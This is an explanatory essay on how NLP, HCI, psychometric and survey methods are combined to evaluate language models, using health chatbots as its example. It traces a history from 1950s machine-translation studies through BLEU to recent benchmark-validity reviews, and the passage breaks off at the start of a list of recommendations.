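# How researchers in language technology, human-computer interaction and psychology work together on evaluating language models

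## What does each field mean by evaluation?

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write responses to what a person types. Evaluating one means collecting evidence about how well it does some task and deciding what conclusions that evidence supports. Most of the routine methods come from natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and tests systems that handle human language. But evaluation also involves writing test questions, asking people for judgments and watching people use a product, which other fields have worked on for decades. Human-computer interaction (HCI) studies how people use computer systems and designs systems around the people who use them. Psychometrics is the science of measuring psychological qualities with tests. Survey methodology studies how sampling, question wording and questionnaire layout affect people's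 answers.

Researchers from all four fields may mean quite different activities when they say they are evaluating a model. One example is evaluating whether a chatbot gives good health advice. In a poll of US adults by the health policy organisation KFF (2026), 29% said they used AI tools or chatbots for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier.

### Four ways to test a health chatbot

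An NLP researcher would probably use a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, to compare models. An item is a single question or task, such as a short description of a patient followed by several possible diagnoses. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) gathered 30 public medical benchmarks and ran 61 models on them. For 19 of the benchmarks, a program could check the answers against a key. The rest require free-text answers, so the team used model judges, which are language models that score the outputs of other models. They ranked the models by weighted mean win rate, which measures how often a model does better than the others.

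A major advantage of such a test is that anyone can rerun it when a new model appears, but the ranking depends on the test items. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, for example, came first on the benchmarks with an answer key but eighth of twelve on the open-ended ones. The test also doesn't involve patients using any of the models.

An HCI researcher would want to see patients using chatbots, and so would run a user study, in which researchers observe or measure people while they use a system. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) followed 25 patients in China for four weeks. The patients chose their own chatbots and kept a structured diary of what they asked, whether they trusted the answer, what their doctor said and what they did when the doctor and chatbot disagreed. The researchers collected 587 entries, interviewed every patient at the end and sorted the material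 into themes. Eighteen of the 25 said a chatbot had helped them describe their symptoms more precisely to a doctor. One woman with a perforated eardrum went for an examination at once because answers from two chatbots had emphasized the danger; she also wrote that the advice made her condition sound very serious. Another patient complained that one day's advice often contradicted the previous day's.

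No answer key contains findings like these, but they have limits. The patients had a mean age of 25 and were mostly women already comfortable with AI, and 17 of the 42 recruits dropped out or wrote too little to be useful. A diary also cannot establish whether the advice was medically correct.

HCI researchers also run experiments. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies at Google Research with 163 people in all. The qualitative work suggested that a chatbot should ask for details people do not think to volunteer. In a randomised, blinded comparison, participants then rated a chatbot that asked for such details as more helpful, relevant and tailored than a baseline.

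A survey methodologist who hears that people find a chatbot helpful will want to know which people were asked and how the question was worded. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reported for the Pew Research Center that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. This finding covers only users, so it may leave out people who tried a chatbot once, got poor advice and gave up.

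Wording matters as much. The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) compares two polls. In KFF's poll, from late February, about 3 in 10 adults had sought health information from AI tools and chatbots in the past year. In Pew's, from the previous October, about 2 in 10 got such information from AI chatbots "at least sometimes". The polls differ in date, time frame and the name they use for the technology, so the gap alone is not evidence that use grew. The mode of interview matters too. The February poll reached 1,343 adults online and by telephone, in English and Spanish, according to SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026). Those choices affect whether people without internet access or fluent English are included. The same concerns apply to annotators (also called raters), the people who label or rate text for a dataset or an evaluation.

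A psychometrician would start earlier, by defining "good". Good health advice is a construct, an abstract quality that researchers can measure only through observable signs. It could mean that the facts are right, that the advice is safe, that a layperson can follow it, or that the person ends up getting the right care, whether that is resting at home or calling an ambulance. Each meaning needs a different measurement instrument, which is anything that produces measurements, such as test items, a questionnaire, annotation guidelines, a classifier or a scoring rule. Psychometricians also have statistical tools for studying an instrument item by item. The main one is item response theory, a family of models that estimate test-takers' ability and items' difficulty together. Before using these tools, psychometricians check two properties.

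### Consistent and wrong

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. A test can be highly reliable and still have almost no construct validity.

Suppose four chatbots take a 100-question multiple-choice medical exam two weeks in a row. In a separate trial, 100 people per chatbot describe a health problem to it in their own words, and doctors count how many of these people then choose the right level of care.

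| Chatbot | Exam, week 1 | Exam, week 2 | People choosing the right care |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 91 | 42 |
| B | 80 | 79 | 55 |
| C | 70 | 71 | 48 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 57 |

The exam is extremely consistent, with a correlation of 0.997 between the two weeks, where 1 would be a perfect match. However, the correlation between the first week's scores and the last column is −0.72. A health service that bought chatbot A for its exam score would have bought the worst of the four for its patients. The exam may be a good exam, but it supplies all the relevant facts and a list of possible answers. A worried person supplies neither, and success then depends on whether the chatbot asks for what is missing and explains itself clearly. Repeating the exam would give a more precise estimate of exam performance, but would not measure how well the chatbot helps patients.

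However, a test must be somewhat reliable to be valid. In classical test theory, the correlation between a test and any outside measure cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability, so a reliability of 0.25 caps that correlation at 0.5.

In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) looked for a gap of this kind in MedQA, a widely used benchmark built from US medical licensing questions. They matched each question to ten real hospital cases in which the same drug or diagnosis appeared in the doctor's plan. GPT-4 scored 71% on the benchmark and 28% on the real cases. Llama 3 scored lower on the benchmark, at 54%, but higher on the real cases, at 48%. When GPT-4 had answered an exam question correctly, it was right on 29% of the matched cases, barely above its 28% overall, so a correct exam answer was almost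 no help in predicting how it would do on those cases.

This was a proof of concept on models that are now old. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, and two cases that share a diagnosis may not be equally hard. Comparison with an outside outcome is also only one of several kinds of validity evidence. Even so, the reversal makes it hard to treat a MedQA score as a general measure of medical knowledge.

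### The decisions in any evaluation

Evaluators in every field must decide what to measure, which items to use, who judges the answers, on what scale, how to aggregate the results and what they can conclude. They often make some of these decisions by habit. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviews 71 studies in which people judged health answers written by language models, and its counts show which decisions are made this way.

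On what to measure, 45 of the studies assessed factual correctness and only 12 assessed potential for harm. Five gave no definitions of the qualities they rated. Others used the same word for different things: what one study meant by "usefulness" the reviewers had to file under relevance, another's under completeness or clarity. (Yang and colleagues themselves use "reliability" for the trustworthiness of a model's answers, a different matter from the consistency of a measurement.)

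The choice of test items determines which failures an evaluation can detect. Exam questions are complete and neutrally worded, but *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), which analysed health questions from large collections of chatbot conversations, found that real questions often are not. People unintentionally left out context, got into repetitive loops, and asked leading questions that could push a model into agreeing with them. A test made up only of exam questions cannot detect a chatbot's failures on such questions.

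Of the 71 studies, 51 used clinicians from a single specialty as judges, and most panels had five members or fewer. In some studies clinicians rated how comprehensible the answers were, though patients are better placed to assess this. Twenty-four studies used a five-point scale, and 23 used a rubric that the researchers had written for the study. Only two relied solely on a validated, standardised assessment tool.

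Averaging scores can hide differences that matter. Two chatbots can both average 4 out of 5 for safety when one scores 4 every time and the other scores 5 on three answers out of four and 1 on the fourth. Few doctors would consider them equally safe. A win rate, such as the one in *Medmarks*, also depends on which other models are in the comparison.

The conclusions an evaluator may draw depend on all the earlier choices. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave three models complete written scenarios, and the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public who worked through the same scenarios with the same models' help named one in fewer than 34.5%. The higher figure supports a claim about models that receive a full case description, but no claim about the public.

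### Few people closely, many at a distance

The gap between those two figures matches a distinction that Heuer and Buschek (2021), both HCI researchers, drew five years earlier in *Methods for the Design and Evaluation of HCI+NLP Systems*, written for the first workshop on bridging HCI and NLP. They describe HCI researchers as working directly and in depth with a small number of people, and NLP researchers as involving many more people indirectly, as suppliers of training data or judges of a system's output. The two health studies fit this description well. Cao and colleagues know what one patient asked on the eighth day of her illness diary, while the people behind the benchmarks in *Medmarks* wrote their questions and answer keys once and had no further part in the testing.

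Heuer and Buschek made five proposals for combining the two approaches:

1. **User-centred NLP.** Researchers test whether the intended users understand a system's output and explanations. One fake-news detector, which worked from writing style, reached F1 scores (a standard accuracy measure) of 80 and above, yet its explanations meant little to people in pilot studies.
2. **Co-creation.** Users help decide what problem a system should solve, before anyone builds it.
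3. **Experience sampling.** An app puts short questions to people during their daily lives, so that the text they contribute arrives with its time, place and circumstances.
4. **Crowdsourcing.** Researchers keep the shared benchmark, but each run sends tasks to remote participants.
5. **User models.** A computational model of user behaviour stands in for people in routine tests.

The last idea has since developed into the simulated user, a language model that plays a person in a test conversation. Heuer and Buschek warned that such models cannot replace humans. Bean and colleagues later supported this warning when they found that simulated patients did better with the chatbots than real participants had, and that the simulated results correlated only weakly with the real ones.

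Heuer and Buschek wanted HCI to change too. If HCI researchers agreed on common tasks and asked participants the same questions, they could compare results across studies, as NLP researchers do. In their short position paper, Heuer and Buschek don't test whether any of the five methods improves an evaluation.

### Borrowing, consulting and designing together

In the same paper they report finding no good examples of "true interdisciplinary collaborations" that contributed to both fields. HCI researchers mostly applied existing language technology without adding to it, and NLP researchers claimed benefits for users without running user studies. Whether this finding still holds depends on what counts as collaboration, so it helps to distinguish three degrees of it.

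Borrowing means taking a method from another field's literature and applying it oneself. Alaa and colleagues borrowed construct validity, which Cronbach and Meehl set out for psychological tests in 1955, and applied it to machine learning. The guide *How to do human evaluation* makes borrowing easier by explaining questionnaires, experimental designs and the related statistics to NLP researchers with no experience of user studies. Borrowing takes little effort and is often enough, but nobody trained in the method is there to notice a misuse.

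Consulting brings in an expert from another field, but only for part of a project whose purpose others have already set. In *Lessons from a User Experience Evaluation of NLP Interfaces* (2025), user-experience experts assessed four interfaces that NLP researchers had used in past human evaluations. Their assessment led to recommendations for getting more consistent responses from annotators, but they had no say in what those evaluations measured.

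In joint design, people from different fields make the decisions together, including what to measure and which result would count against the system. The study by Bean and colleagues comes close to this. Doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, and the authors' affiliations include an internet research institute, a primary care department, a biomedical engineering institute and the National Health Service. But affiliations are weak evidence of joint design, because a co-author may have done no more than a consultant would. An account of who decided what is better evidence.

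Joint work also begins more slowly. In *An IDR Framework of Opportunities and Barriers between HCI and NLP*, Inie and Derczynski (2021), one from HCI and one from NLP, compared their fields by debating each other's methods. One obstacle they list is the word "coding", which means writing software to NLP researchers and labelling themes in interview transcripts to HCI researchers.

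## When did psychologists and HCI researchers first help to evaluate language technology?

Psychologists began working on evaluation in the 1950s, when there was hardly any language technology to evaluate. In *Some Psychological Methods for Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, the Harvard psychologists Miller and Beebe-Center (1956) looked for a scale for the quality of machine translation. They imitated a translation program by hand, using a card for each French or German word that listed its possible English equivalents, and asked ten or eleven speakers of each language to rate the results from 0 to 100. The judges disagreed widely and complained bitterly about the task. Other people who rated the same texts without seeing the originals gave similar scores, so the judges had probably been rating the English more than the translation.

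Miller and Beebe-Center thought a reading comprehension test would come closer to the purpose of translating, which is to communicate. They put off creating one because good questions take skill to write and they would have to try the test out on large groups.

### Pfafflin's test at Bell Laboratories

Nine years later Sheila Pfafflin ran such a test at Bell Telephone Laboratories, reported in *Evaluation of Machine Translations by Reading Comprehension Tests and Subjective Judgments* (Pfafflin, 1965). She took eight passages from a Russian journal of electrical engineering, each in a published human translation and a translation by an IBM program. Two electrical engineers wrote 41 multiple-choice questions from the Russian text. Pfafflin had 27 of the laboratory's technical staff answer the questions without reading the passages. They got 14.6 right on average, compared with the 10.25 expected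 from random guessing, so she used 14.6 as her baseline.

In the main test, 64 people read four passages in human translation and four in machine translation, then answered questions about them from memory. They averaged 32.7 correct answers for the human translations and 28.4 for the machine ones. When another 32 people could look back at the text, the scores rose to 34.1 and 32.2, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

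Engineers could evidently get most of the facts from a machine translation, but it took effort and they didn't enjoy it. The machine versions took longer to read, 4.6 minutes a passage against 3.7, though readers sped up with practice. Of the readers who gave an opinion, only 10% thought the machine translations adequate in themselves, and another 86% thought them good enough for deciding whether to order a better one.

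Pfafflin also tried ratings again, with a narrower question. Her judges sorted single sentences into clear, unclear and meaningless, ignoring style and grammar. Different groups of judges ranked the machine-translated sentences in nearly the same order, with correlations above 0.9, but the percentage of sentences they called clear was much less stable. Mixing human and machine translations together raised that percentage from 77% to 91% for the human translations and lowered it from 49% to 39% for the machine translations. Clarity scores were also only weakly related to comprehension scores, and the relation was not significant in her data. Pfafflin advised against relying on clarity scores alone.

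She added that the evaluation problem would be "radically changed" if programs ever produced translations that were grammatical but not necessarily accurate. Fluent language models have arguably since changed it in this way.

### Carroll's experiment for ALPAC

The best-known of the early experiments came out of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which the National Academy of Sciences had set up to advise US agencies on machine translation. John B. Carroll, a psychologist at Harvard's Graduate School of Education, served on it with linguists and computer scientists. In *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, Carroll (1966) objected to comprehension tests because someone has to write new questions for every text, and one set may be easier than another. He wanted a fixed scale that would work for any translation.

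The committee's discussions led him to two qualities. Intelligibility is how much a translation reads like normal, well-edited prose. Fidelity is how little it distorts the meaning of the original.

To make the intelligibility scale, Carroll sorted about 200 translated sentences, which he kept out of the main experiment, into nine piles. He re-sorted them until each pile seemed uniform and the steps between neighbouring piles seemed equal. Psychologists call this the method of equal-appearing intervals. He then wrote a description of each pile and revised the wording with his seminar students. A sentence rated 9 "reads like ordinary text", the general idea of a 5 is clear "only after considerable study", and a 1 is hopelessly unintelligible.

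Carroll measured fidelity indirectly. The rater first studied the translation, then saw the original and rated how much it added, which he called informativeness. A 1 meant that the original added nothing and a 9 that it completely changed or reversed the meaning, so a high score indicated an unfaithful translation. He later added a 0 for cases where the translator had supplied something helpful from the context.

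Carroll used six English translations of a Russian book on cybernetics. One was a published, supposedly careful human translation, two were quick human translations, and three were machine translations. He drew 36 sentences at random from each of four passages, 144 in all.

He also recruited two groups of 18 raters. The first were Harvard science students with high verbal test scores and no Russian, who judged informativeness against a careful new English translation by two Harvard Slavic scholars. The second, mostly graduate students and teachers, read Russian well and judged informativeness against the Russian original.

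Carroll made six booklets so that no rater would see the same sentence in two translations, because reading one would make the next easier to understand. Each booklet contained all 144 sentences, with a different translation of each sentence in every booklet. Three raters from each group worked through each booklet, so every translation of a sentence received three ratings per group. After an hour's training, raters read the sentences in random order, one to a page, and used a stopwatch to time how long they took to read each one and rate its intelligibility.

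The students' mean ratings, from Carroll's shorter report in ALPAC's own volume, were as follows.

| Translation | Mean intelligibility (1–9) |
|---|---|
| Human, published | 8.30 |
| Human, quick | 8.21 |
| Human, quick (another translator) | 7.36 |
| Machine, program B | 5.72 |
| Machine, program A | 5.50 |
| Machine, program C | 4.73 |

Every human translation did significantly better than every machine translation, although some machine-translated sentences outscored some human ones. Both groups took about twice as long to read and rate the machine's sentences. The reading times also gave some support to the spacing of the nine points, which Carroll had set by his own impression alone, because average reading time fell in almost a straight line as average intelligibility rose.

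The students who knew no Russian were more reliable raters than the Russian readers. When people in the same group rated the same sentence for intelligibility, the variance was 1.41 among the students and 1.75 among the Russian readers, or standard deviations of about 1.2 and 1.3 points. The difference can't be attributed to knowledge of Russian alone, because Carroll had picked the students for verbal ability and scientific interests but had not screened the Russian readers for either. He had also told the Russian readers to use their Russian to puzzle out the meaning. The result still supports the idea that an evaluator with a good reference translation can manage without bilingual experts.

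Average scores for intelligibility and fidelity were almost perfectly correlated, but the two could differ on a single sentence. The students gave 8.33 for intelligibility to a line from the published human translation, "However, each machine is far from being called an automaton". The Russian means that not every machine may be called an automaton, and when the students saw the correct version, they rated its informativeness, or how much it added to the translation, at 5.67. One of the programs had produced "However, by far not every machine is called automatic machine", which scored lower for intelligibility, at 7.00, but the correct version added much less to it, at 2.00.

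Carroll's experiment was closer to joint design than most later evaluations, judging by who decided what. A mixed committee chose which qualities to measure, Carroll, a psychologist, built the instrument, Slavic scholars made the reference translation, and two outside experts advised on the statistics. The people whose programs he tested had no comparable role in the design.

### More sentences or more raters?

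Carroll also published estimates of how much each source of variation contributed to his scores, so that others could plan their own studies. For the students' intelligibility ratings, two of the estimates matter most. The interaction between translation and sentence has a variance of 0.79, because a program may handle one sentence better than its rivals and the next one worse. Rater error has a variance of 1.41. If an evaluator collects *n* ratings for each of *r* sentences, and ignores differences between passages for the moment, the standard error of a translation's mean score is

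SE = √[(0.79 + 1.41/*n*) / *r*]

With 144 sentences and three ratings of each, as in the experiment, this gives √(1.26/144), or 0.094. With 288 sentences and one rating of each, it gives √(2.20/288), or 0.087. The second plan is more precise with 288 ratings than the first is with 432, because extra ratings of the same sentence reduce only the rater error, while extra sentences reduce both terms. By this formula, rating each sentence once is the most precise way to use any fixed number of ratings.

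However, if each sentence has only one rating, an evaluator can't tell a bad sentence from a harsh rater, so some sentences need repeated ratings to estimate the error. The formula also assumes that many people share the work. If one person rated all 288 sentences, that person's severity would affect the whole average. Carroll recommended at least three or four raters.

Most of the benefit of extra sentences is lost unless they come from new passages. Carroll's estimate for the interaction between translation and passage is only 0.078, but its contribution to the variance shrinks with more passages, not with more sentences. With four passages, it adds about 0.02 to the variance under either plan, and both standard errors are roughly 0.17.

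Carroll ended by describing how a standing evaluation service might work. It would keep a stock of comparison sentences on many subjects and from many translation systems, spread evenly in quality from very bad to very good. To test a new system, the staff would mix its sentences at random into the stock and have a trained panel judge them all. Pfafflin had found that the same sentence seemed clearer when the sentences around it were worse. The service would address this problem by comparing every new system with the same stock.

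He thought intelligibility ratings alone would be enough for most practical purposes, but advised keeping the fidelity scale to guard against a system whose output was readable but wrong. The two ratings normally added up to about 10, so a total far from 10, such as the 14 for the published line about the automaton, was a warning.

Carroll considered the validity of his ratings "more or less self-evident", though he thought someone should check them against comprehension tests like Pfafflin's. Validity was the weakest part of his work, because he had shown that raters could agree about translations and that reading times were consistent with their ratings, but not that people could do more with a highly rated translation than with a poorly rated one.

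### The DARPA tests of 1992 and 1993

ALPAC's report was unfavourable to machine translation, and US funding for it fell sharply. By the early 1990s another government sponsor, the defence research agency DARPA, was paying for three systems that were very hard to compare. One translated French using statistics, one translated Spanish using linguistic knowledge and a human helper, and one helped people with limited Japanese write English translations. In *Evaluation of Machine Translation*, White, O'Connell and Carlson, who worked for the contractor PRC and the Department of Defense, describe how they tested all three.

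For the 1992 evaluation, professionals translated *Wall Street Journal* articles into French, Spanish and Japanese, and the systems translated them back into English. Twelve readers then answered multiple-choice questions modelled on the Scholastic Aptitude Test, the US college entrance exam. The questions about an article were the same whichever language it had been translated from. No reader saw the same article or the same system twice, a precaution Carroll had also taken. An article first written in English may be unusually easy to translate back into English, which is a drawback of this method. Perhaps partly for such reasons, the systems also translated articles written in the foreign languages, and panels of three professional translators marked the errors in the translations of both kinds of article.

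The panels were slow, at 26 minutes a passage. In a trial for the 1993 round, White and colleagues used nine readers who knew none of the foreign languages. To rate adequacy, the readers judged how much of the meaning of each short piece of a human translation was present in the system's version. To rate fluency, they judged each sentence only on its English. These measures closely resemble Carroll's fidelity and intelligibility. On a five-point scale, rating adequacy took 11 minutes a passage and rating fluency took four.

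The team compared the methods by an F-ratio, which is the variance between systems' average scores divided by the typical variance within one system's scores. A higher ratio means that the method separates the systems more clearly. The expert panel's ratio was 2.2. The amateurs were quicker and also separated the systems more clearly when they rated adequacy on a five-point scale (4.1) or fluency (3.3). However, adequacy on a three-point scale had a ratio of only 1.3. All of these ratios are uncertain because each system's average in the trial came from just six scores.

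A high F-ratio is not evidence that a measure is valid, and White and colleagues seem to have understood this. They found the new ratings better on cost and sensitivity, but still planned a comprehension test for 1993 because it gave insight into performance that the ratings did not. Their affiliations don't suggest a background in psychology, and they appear to have borrowed methods from the field, though carefully.

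### PARADISE and the satisfied caller

Evaluators of spoken dialogue systems, which answered telephone enquiries about things like train times, had been comparing each system's replies with a key of acceptable answers. But two systems can give a caller the same train time through quite different conversations. *PARADISE*, a 1997 paper by Walker, Litman and colleagues at AT&T Labs, proposed using users' satisfaction to determine how much each feature of a conversation should count in the evaluation.

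Their example has two train enquiry systems. One confirms every detail and needs 23 utterances to find an evening train from Turin to Milan. The other confirms details in passing and needs 10, but misunderstands more callers. To say which is better, an evaluator goes through these steps:

1. List the facts that the caller and the system must exchange, such as the departure city and the time of day.
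2. Compare the facts exchanged in each conversation with the correct ones, and correct the success rate for chance. The correction is a statistic called kappa: observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement.
3. Count the costs, such as the number of utterances and the number of repairs after a misunderstanding.
4. Ask the callers how satisfied they were, and use regression to estimate how much success and each cost contribute to their answers.
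5. Score each system as weighted success minus weighted costs, with everything in standard units so that seconds and utterances can go into the same sum.

In the paper's illustration, the cautious system gets 79.5% of the facts right, with 7.9% expected by chance, so its kappa is (0.795 − 0.079)/(1 − 0.079), or 0.78. The brisk system's kappa is 0.56. Whether the cautious system wins overall depends on the callers. If it is one standard unit above average in success and 1.5 above average in length, and the weights derived from callers' answers are 0.6 for success and 0.3 for length, its score is 0.6 − 0.45, or 0.15. If the callers are in a hurry and the weight for length rises to 0.5, the same system scores 0.6 − 0.75, or −0.15.

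Walker and colleagues made the outside check that Carroll had left for later part of their method. They took their criterion, user satisfaction, from HCI's concern with usability, and based the weights on data from users rather than on the evaluator's preferences. But they used invented data throughout to explain the framework, so the paper is not evidence that satisfaction behaves as the model assumes. Satisfaction is also a limited criterion, because a caller who is told the wrong departure time can be satisfied with the system until she discovers the mistake.

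### What cheap scores left out

All of these methods needed people for every evaluation. Carroll's 36 raters spent about five and a half hours each, or nearly 200 hours in total. In 2002 researchers at IBM introduced BLEU, an automatic score that needs people only once, to write reference translations. A program calculates what proportion of the single words, and of the two-, three- and four-word sequences, in a system's output also occur in the references. It combines the four proportions into one score and lowers it if the output is too short.

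Miller and Beebe-Center used a similar idea in their 1956 paper, scoring each translation by the share of a reference translation's words it contained. They also tried counting pairs and triples of words, and pooling six references, which raised the scores without significantly changing the ranking. The method worked rather well for human translators, since a student with a good vocabulary usually has decent grammar too. They warned that it was less reliable for machines, because a machine's translation could contain most of the right words and still be unintelligible.

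A system could also produce most of the right words and still be dangerous. Take the reference "The patient should not take this medicine with alcohol." A system that drops the word "not" scores 0.61 on BLEU, where 1 is a perfect match. A system that writes "Patients must avoid drinking while they are on this drug" scores 0, because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference. BLEU's designers meant it for whole collections of text, where such scoring errors partly average out, and more references would help the second system. But however many references are used, BLEU does not take into account that a missing "not" matters more than a missing "the".

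Automatic scoring was still a considerable gain, because a developer could change a system in the evening and have a score by morning, faster than any panel of Harvard students could rate it. The field's yearly translation competitions went on collecting human ratings, but researchers increasingly used them to check whether an automatic score ranked systems correctly, and much less often to find out whether a reader could understand a translation and use it. BLEU had no equivalent of Pfafflin's comprehension questions or Carroll's stopwatches. It also took no account of who the reader was, so a translation would get the same score whether it was for an engineer who wants the gist of a Russian article or a patient with a new prescription.

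Human ratings became cheap in 2008. The NLP researchers Rion Snow, Brendan O'Connor and colleagues bought labels from strangers on Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and found that on one task the average of about four non-experts was as good as one expert. In the same year, the HCI researchers Aniket Kittur, Ed Chi and Bongwon Suh had workers on the same site rate Wikipedia articles. Many of the answers were careless until the researchers added questions with checkable answers. People came back into evaluation in large numbers, but usually without the selection and the hour of training that Carroll thought important. Later research on annotation has shown how much the design of the task affects the answers.

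### The workshops since 2021

In April 2021, two workshops held on consecutive days at an NLP conference, the European meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), returned to the older questions. One of them, HumEval (2021), was about human evaluation itself. In an invited talk there, the computer scientist Lucia Specia discussed disagreement among evaluators and, in her title, blamed the task. Pfafflin had made a similar point in 1965, when she suggested that her ratings were steadier than those of 1956 partly because she had asked a simpler question.

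The first workshop on HCI and NLP, where Heuer and Buschek presented their five proposals, took place the next day. Its organisers came from Microsoft Research, Cornell and the University of Massachusetts, and included Brendan O'Connor. In the introduction to ACL's *Bridging Human–Computer Interaction and Natural Language Processing* (2021), they gave two reasons for holding it: more people were using language technology in everyday life, and the technology depended more and more on data that people produce. They hoped that HCI would help NLP researchers to work in line with people's needs. Evaluation was only one of the subjects of the 18 papers, which ranged from spellchecking for children to Afrikaans poetry and included one on evaluating speech recognition in context and one on when readers believe a machine translation. The series has continued, and ACL's *Proceedings of the Fourth Workshop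 on Bridging Human-Computer Interaction and Natural Language Processing* (2025) record a meeting in Suzhou that November.

HCI researchers then put evaluation on the programme of CHI, their field's main conference. At CHI 2024, *HEAL* (2024), short for Human-centered Evaluation and Auditing of Language Models, invited HCI and AI researchers to address an "evaluation crisis". The organisers argued that language models were already affecting many applications and posed serious risks to individuals and society, so evaluators needed to start from what the people concerned want to know. Their complaint that NLP's evaluations were failing was a stronger reason than the one given in 2021, which was that NLP could do with another perspective.

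Each later edition had a narrower subject. For the second, according to CHI 2025's list of workshops (2024), the organisers chose the theme "mind the context" and asked for work on evaluation in specific settings. The third, in April 2026, was about AI agents that help with evaluation. According to CHI 2026's list of workshops (2025), practitioners were increasingly handing evaluation work to such agents, and the organisers wanted to discuss which tasks to leave to people and how to evaluate the evaluators. Carroll had used a good part of his experiment to answer the last question for human raters.

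A workshop is much better evidence that people want to work together than that they do, but there is some overlap here. Ziang Xiao of Johns Hopkins helped to organise HEAL in 2025 and 2026 and was also an editor of the 2025 HCI and NLP proceedings. Wei Xu, an NLP researcher at Georgia Tech, gave a keynote at the first HEAL and helped to organise the next two. Psychologists are harder to find, and none of the eleven organisers of the 2026 workshop listed a psychology department.

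## What does measurement theory change in the design of a benchmark?

Psychologists were scarce at these workshops, but by 2021 NLP researchers were already using one of their ideas, construct validity, to criticise benchmarks. They objected that people drew conclusions from benchmark scores that the test items could not support. For example, a model that did well on a handful of language tasks would get credit for understanding language. Social scientists developed measurement theory to get from an abstract idea to a number. Evaluators can use it to check whether a test supports such a conclusion, and to plan a test around the conclusion they hope to draw.

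### The carrot room

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) argue that a small, specific set of tasks cannot represent language understanding or visual understanding in general. They don't deny that benchmarks such as GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, are useful, but they object that researchers had come to treat the scores as measures of these general abilities. They compare this mistake to a museum in the Sesame Street book from which they adapted their title. The museum supposedly shows everything in the world, but it has a room for carrots and a door labelled "Everything Else" that leads outside.

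A small set of tasks can represent a much larger range if it is sampled properly, just as a poll of about a thousand adults can describe a whole country. The stronger objection is that the tasks were specific to a time, a purpose and a source of data. Nobody had defined the full range of tasks that make up language understanding, so nobody could sample it fairly.

Two of the five authors worked in a linguistics department, and another, Alex Hanna of Google Research, had trained as a sociologist. They presented the paper at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2021. The position paper argued from prominent cases, so it did not establish how common the problem was.

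In the same year, Su Lin Blodgett, Hanna Wallach and three colleagues closely examined several tests of whether language models repeat stereotypes in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, including the popular StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. For CrowS-Pairs, crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay) wrote pairs of nearly identical sentences, one more stereotypical than the other. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical sentence. A model with no preference would score about 50%, so a score of 60% looks like evidence of a moderate bias.

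Whether it is depends on the pairs. Suppose one crowdworker thinks that a true generalisation can still be a stereotype, and writes a pair about Dutch people being tall. Another thinks that stereotypes are false and insulting, and writes a pair about women being bad at maths. A model that prefers the sentence about tall Dutch people may only be reflecting average heights, but both pairs count equally towards the score. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, argue that the problem arose because the makers of both benchmarks skipped a step, going straight from a broad definition of stereotyping to an instrument. Crowdworkers had to fill in the rest from their own, possibly contradictory, understandings. Three of the five people who wrote the 2021 paper also worked on this one, so it is not independent support for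 the criticism.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to find out how common these problems are. Andrew Bean, who led it, also led the study of members of the public using health chatbots. The team began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and NLP conferences. A keyword search left 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened out off-topic papers, which left 522. Then 29 experts read the papers in their own areas and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

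The experts recorded four things about each benchmark: the phenomenon its makers wanted to measure (the construct), the task they gave the models, the metric they used to score the answers, and the claims they made from the results. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve primary-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the key.

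| Feature of the benchmark | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Its makers define the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| It scores at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| It reuses data from an existing benchmark | 42.6% |
| It includes items that its makers drew at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| It consists of complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Its makers use error estimates or statistical tests to compare models | 16.0% |
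| Its makers offer evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

The experts judged that 47.8% of the definitions were contested, meaning that other researchers define the phenomenon differently or that it has no clear definition. "Harmlessness" is a typical contested term. Since 78.2% of the benchmarks define their phenomenon, about 41% of all the benchmarks (0.782 × 0.522) have a definition that most people in the field would accept.

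The 16% is probably the least excusable figure, because error estimates are easy to compute. On a benchmark with 500 independent items, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, and many claims of progress rest on smaller differences. The 53.4% may be too high, because it includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

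All of these numbers are less precise than they look. Two experts independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect. For a question with two possible answers, that is equivalent to agreeing about 76% of the time. The review also leaves out anything published since 2024 and benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which are often the ones in their product announcements.

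The 29 experts who judged the benchmarks' validity came from NLP and machine learning, the same fields as the people who had made the benchmarks, so they were mostly borrowing measurement theory from outside their fields. The paper's many authors do include Raji and the cognitive neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield. The experts knew the tasks well, but a panel of test developers might have been stricter about what counts as evidence.

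From their findings Bean and colleagues derived eight recommendations, each with a short checklist:

1. **Define the phenomenon.** Say what the definition leaves out, and score separate skills separately.
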